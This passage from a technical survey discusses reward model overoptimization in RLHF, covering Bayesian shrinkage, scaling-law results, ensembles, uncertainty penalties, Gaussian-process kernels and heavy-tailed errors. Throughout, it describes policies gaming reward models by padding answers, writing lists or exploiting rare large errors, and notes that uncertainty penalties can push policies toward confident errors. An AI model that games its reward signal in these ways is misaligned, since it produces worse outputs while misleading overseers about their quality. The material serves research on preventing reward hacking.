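which is 1/2 here, so it predicts 1.77 for the chosen response. A model that assumes a noise variance of only 0.25 multiplies by 0.8 and predicts 2.84. But the raw scores and both sets of predictions all put the same response first, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. In this example, the Bayesian correction prevents disappointment but doesn't find a better response.

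Shrinking scores towards the prior mean changes which response is chosen only if some responses are more uncertain than others. Suppose that true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that 50 of 100 responses resemble the training data and have a noise variance of 0.25, while the other 50 are unfamiliar and have a noise variance of 4. The highest raw score almost always belongs to an unfamiliar response. That score averages about 5.0, while the response's true reward averages about 1.0. The correct posterior mean is 0.8 times the raw score for a familiar response and 0.2 times the raw score for an unfamiliar one. Choosing the highest posterior mean therefore almost always selects a familiar response, with an average true reward of about 2.0.

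The best argument for using a Gaussian process as an optimisation target is that its posterior mean automatically moves closer to the prior where there is less relevant data, as measured by the kernel. Training encourages a neural reward model to do this only for responses like those in its training data.

### The score rises while the reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons and optimised policies against these.

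They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d),

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how fast errors overtake them. By the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. By the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they later tested n = 60,000.

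The noise in the opening example can't produce this fall. In that example, the expected true reward is always half the score, so it keeps rising as one compares more candidates. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving more points for length after the extra words have stopped helping.

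Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Like stopping early, a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't increase the gold reward at a given distance, though this may have depended on the training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If k rounds cover a total distance d, with a new reward model for each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, that gain is b·d, so covering the same distance in five rounds would multiply it by 2.6. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

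### How far can a given number of comparisons take a policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, relate the possible gain to the number of comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt.

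The formula combines two limits, one from the KL divergence and one from the data. A policy that moves a KL divergence of K from its starting point can raise the average of a Gaussian reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to any one prompt. The policy can at best choose the response with the highest reward among these, and the highest of N Gaussian rewards averages about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

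With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.2. With the smaller dataset, increasing the KL divergence above 6.4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,600 responses, can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the allowed KL divergence in proportion to log(pM).

They tested how the result depends on M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then optimised over 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, by best-of-n and by reweighting the responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. A straight line in √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest reward models, a straight line in log M fitted about as well. They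 did not train a policy or use human judgments.

The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a response that nobody has compared keeps its prior mean. It leaves out the generalisation by similarity that a kernel provides. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in the experiment, because none of the test responses had appeared in a comparison. The reward models did improve the choice of responses, so they must have generalised. The good fit is therefore an empirical regularity that the theorem doesn't explain.

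A kernel can in principle overcome the data limit. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, a few hundred comparisons may be enough to estimate the weights well. The model can then rank any number of new responses, and K becomes the main limit. But a wrong kernel can make the policy worse than before, whereas a lack of data can at worst fail to improve it if the rewards are independent and the posterior mean is correct.

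### Subtracting the uncertainty

If a posterior is correct, choosing the response with the highest posterior mean gives the highest expected reward. Pessimism, which lowers a predicted reward where the model is uncertain, can then only reduce the expected reward. It is useful when the posterior may be wrong, or when avoiding risk is a goal in itself.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract. They imagine an adversary who can replace the model's probability distribution for a reward with a worse one, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

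−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average is over the original distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian, this simplifies to

mean − variance/(2β).

β is set to the weight on the KL penalty in the policy's objective, which leaves nothing to tune. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain mean, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest reward with nonzero probability under the model.

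In the earlier example, returning a library book late had a nearly certain reward of −0.3, while releasing gene-edited mosquitoes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The robust reward of the release is −1/(2β), so the rule prefers the late book if β is below 1.67. At β = 0.1, the release gets −5, which is five standard deviations below its mean and far more cautious than subtracting one. Hahami and colleagues say that they set the two values of β equal for simplicity and that the values could differ.

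The Gaussian shortcut can also fail for an ensemble. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1.

| β | Exact robust reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At β = 0.1, the shortcut gives a reward far below the lowest score of any model in the ensemble.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether to be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues derive the mean *plus* variance/(2β) when they instead treat the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. They didn't test either formula by training a policy.

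Comparison data leave the overall level of the rewards uncertain. It therefore makes more sense to penalize the variance of the difference in reward between a response and a reference response to the same prompt than the variance of the response's reward alone.

### Five reward models instead of one

Developers more often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model again supplied the gold reward.

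They tested best-of-n with n up to 12,500. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

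These results depend on how much of their error the models share. The table shows the average true reward of the response with the highest mean score, again chosen from 100 candidates, when each model's error has variance 1.

| Error variance shared by all models | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| half | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| all | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

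*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

To make the errors more independent, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling, summaries selected using an ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of these models' errors.

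Reward models in an ensemble shared some errors even when their pretraining differed. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant on the ensemble's score, about 50% of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the training data. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models gave higher scores to the changed outputs, so measuring disagreement between the models did not reveal the problem.

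Eisenstein and colleagues suggest trying methods that take account of distance from the training data, and cite Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process as an example. Such a method might help with summaries much longer than any in the data, but it would probably do less about the lists. About one in twelve training answers was a list, so each new list would be close to the training data and its variance under a Gaussian process would be low. The problem was how many lists the policy wrote, which a variance computed for one response at a time can't detect.

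### Recent trials of uncertainty penalties

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* tests its mean-variance head in reinforcement learning, with a penalty on uncertainty. The researchers trained a policy with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate was 14.6% before training, and the table shows its highest win rate during training and when that occurred.

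| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Predicted mean minus uncertainty penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalty raised the peak win rate and delayed the decline that followed. Without the penalty, the same reward model did about as well as an ordinary one. With a penalty five times as large, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The win rate fell after its peak with every method, so a developer would also need to know when to stop optimising.

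It is less clear why the penalty works. It measures uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. If all the standard deviations are 1, a response with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while one that scores 6 points higher has an overlap of 0.01. The higher-scoring response therefore gets almost no penalty, although we would expect a response that exploits the model to have an implausibly high score. Subtracting the predicted standard deviation instead sounds more sensible but led to worse results.

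*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of group-based training, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the paper's example, a padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8. The padded answer raises the group average to 9, so training pushes the policy slightly away from the good answer and strongly toward the padded one.

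Their remedy is to multiply each response's adjusted score by signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance). This is the shrinkage factor from the opening example, but here it can change which response is chosen because each response has its own noise variance. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments measure only how well the model predicts ratings on existing data. On the half of the responses where the model was most confident, it explained 54% of the variance in ratings on one dataset, 79% on another and 98% on a third, which was 2 to 3 percentage points more than the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

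### Do kernels resist attack?

None of the experiments above trains a language-model policy against a Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel. The closest methods, like the one by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, use the uncertainty of a linear reward head. For nonlinear kernels, the evidence comes from attacks on classifiers and from engineering design.

In theory, kernel-based models should offer some resistance, because an attacker can't gain much from a change that is small in kernel distance. By the norm bound behind the earlier guarantees, the scores of two responses can differ by at most the norm of the fitted function times the kernel distance between the responses. With a norm of 3 and a similarity of 0.99, the largest possible difference is 0.42.

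The choice of kernel still matters. Suppose a linear head multiplies 2,000 numbers by weights of +1 or −1. Changing each number by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by 20. This is within the bound because the function's norm is about 45.

The same bound also limits how much score a policy can lose by making a small but harmful change. In the first example, switching from two tablets to twelve would lower its score by at most 0.42. Attacks on image classifiers usually assume that the small change shouldn't affect the answer, whereas a policy can also make changes that should affect the score but don't.

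In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy slightly altered images of handwritten digits to fool several classifiers. A radial basis function network, which resembles an RBF kernel method, misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but with very low confidence, while ordinary networks made their errors with high confidence.

*How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found similar behavior in Gaussian processes attacked with full knowledge of the models. The models' uncertainty was often unusual on the altered inputs, and simple thresholds on it rejected those inputs in many tests, but not all.

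*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) bounds the highest and lowest probability that the classifier can give to any input in a region around a test point, instead of trying particular attacks. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, spam and handwritten digits, more accurate approximations of the posterior made the classifier more robust, which is another reason to be careful with the Laplace approximation.

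In reward learning, rejecting uncertain inputs corresponds to penalising the reward model's variance. But a policy trained with that penalty scores higher when the variance is low, so training pushes it toward errors the reward model is confident about. Success at rejecting attacks on a fixed classifier therefore doesn't show that the penalty would still work when a policy is optimised against it.

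### Optimising designs from a fixed dataset

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) sets a problem much closer to RLHF. Each method gets a fixed set of designs, such as DNA sequences or robot bodies, with their measured scores. It must then propose 128 better designs without testing any of them. The benchmark then measures the true scores of those designs.

One method fits a neural network and changes the designs step by step to raise the network's prediction. Another fits a Gaussian process and selects designs by expected improvement. The method in the last column works like the first, but its conservative network is trained to give lower estimates for designs unlike the data. The table shows the true score of the best of the 128 designs, averaged over eight runs, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the scores of the worst and best designs in a larger hidden dataset.

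| Task | Best training design | Gaussian process | Network | Conservative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Drug molecule | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Network architecture | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ant robot body | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
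| Hopper robot controller | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 2.06 |

The Gaussian process beat the ordinary network on four of the eight tasks. On the Ant task, the search started from the 128 best robot designs in the dataset and followed the network's predictions, but every design it ended with was worse than the best one it started with. The conservative network, however, beat the Gaussian process on seven tasks, which suggests that pessimism mattered more than the choice between a kernel and a network.

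The median score of the 128 designs shows how well each method typically did. On the Ant task, the median was 0.57 for the Gaussian process and 0.13 for the ordinary network. On the D'Kitty task, it was 0.88 for the Gaussian process and 0.51 for the network. On both robot tasks and both DNA tasks, the Gaussian process's median design was almost exactly as good as the best training design, so the method seems to have stayed close to its training data, which avoided bad designs but also missed good ones. On the superconductor task, the Gaussian process had the lower median, 0.30 compared with 0.48 for the network.

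The benchmark doesn't cleanly compare the two kinds of model. The Gaussian process proposed the candidates, but a separate learned model scored them, so the method could also exploit that model's errors. Expected improvement favors uncertain designs because it was made for settings where one can test a design and learn from a failure. The benchmark did not include a pessimistic Gaussian process. The designs have measured properties like speed, so the results don't show how either model would handle human judgments.

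### Fooling a smooth Gaussian process

With an RBF kernel, a policy gains by moving far from the data only when the familiar options are all bad, as with the coffee spills. But the policy can also find errors close to the data, where the variance is low.

A wrong kernel is one cause of such errors. Swapping the colors in the earlier Binaryworld calculation gives a predicted reward of +0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.40, for a block with five blue cells. The block's true reward is −1. A policy choosing between this block and one known to be worth 0 would choose this block, even if it subtracted one standard deviation from the prediction.

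A policy can also exploit a model whose inputs leave out something people value. Suppose an assistant has 100 words for each answer, and people value both reassurance and accuracy in proportion to the square root of the number of words spent on each. An even split is worth √50 + √50 = 14.1. If the model's inputs describe only the reassurance, the policy will spend all 100 words on it. The reward from reassurance rises from 7.1 to 10, while the true reward falls from 14.1 to 10. If the training data include many answers with 100 words of reassurance, the model's predictive variance stays low as well. Comparing more answers wouldn't help unless someone also added accuracy to the inputs.

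Embeddings can leave out features, for example through feature collapse. If a dangerous answer has the same embedding as a safe one, a Gaussian process on that embedding is no harder to exploit than an ordinary reward head. Full fine-tuning can teach a neural reward model to separate the two answers, but only if the training comparisons include answers like these.

### Rare but enormous errors

How much a KL penalty protects against errors also depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

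Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t² chance of producing a response that the reward model overrates by more than t. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses raises its average score by at least about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains as much at a KL divergence of 0.00015. By producing larger and rarer errors, the policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true reward. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, an average gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

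Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can do this whenever the errors are heavy-tailed. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward, they proved that the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. In practice, errors are probably not independent of true reward, since length, for example, can affect both.

They then looked at the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger model's scores were close to Gaussian, but its scores on random token strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found little to exploit. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and both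 models are small by current standards.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel is bounded, because it never exceeds the norm of the fitted function when the prior variance is 1. A linear head is also bounded if the network rescales its embeddings to a fixed length, and developers can bound any other neural reward by passing it through a logistic function. Heavy tails therefore give little reason to prefer kernels, but they do affect pessimism. If a model's own uncertainty about a reward has a heavy lower tail, the average of exp(−r/β) is infinite, so the exact robust reward is minus infinity for every β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the distribution then.
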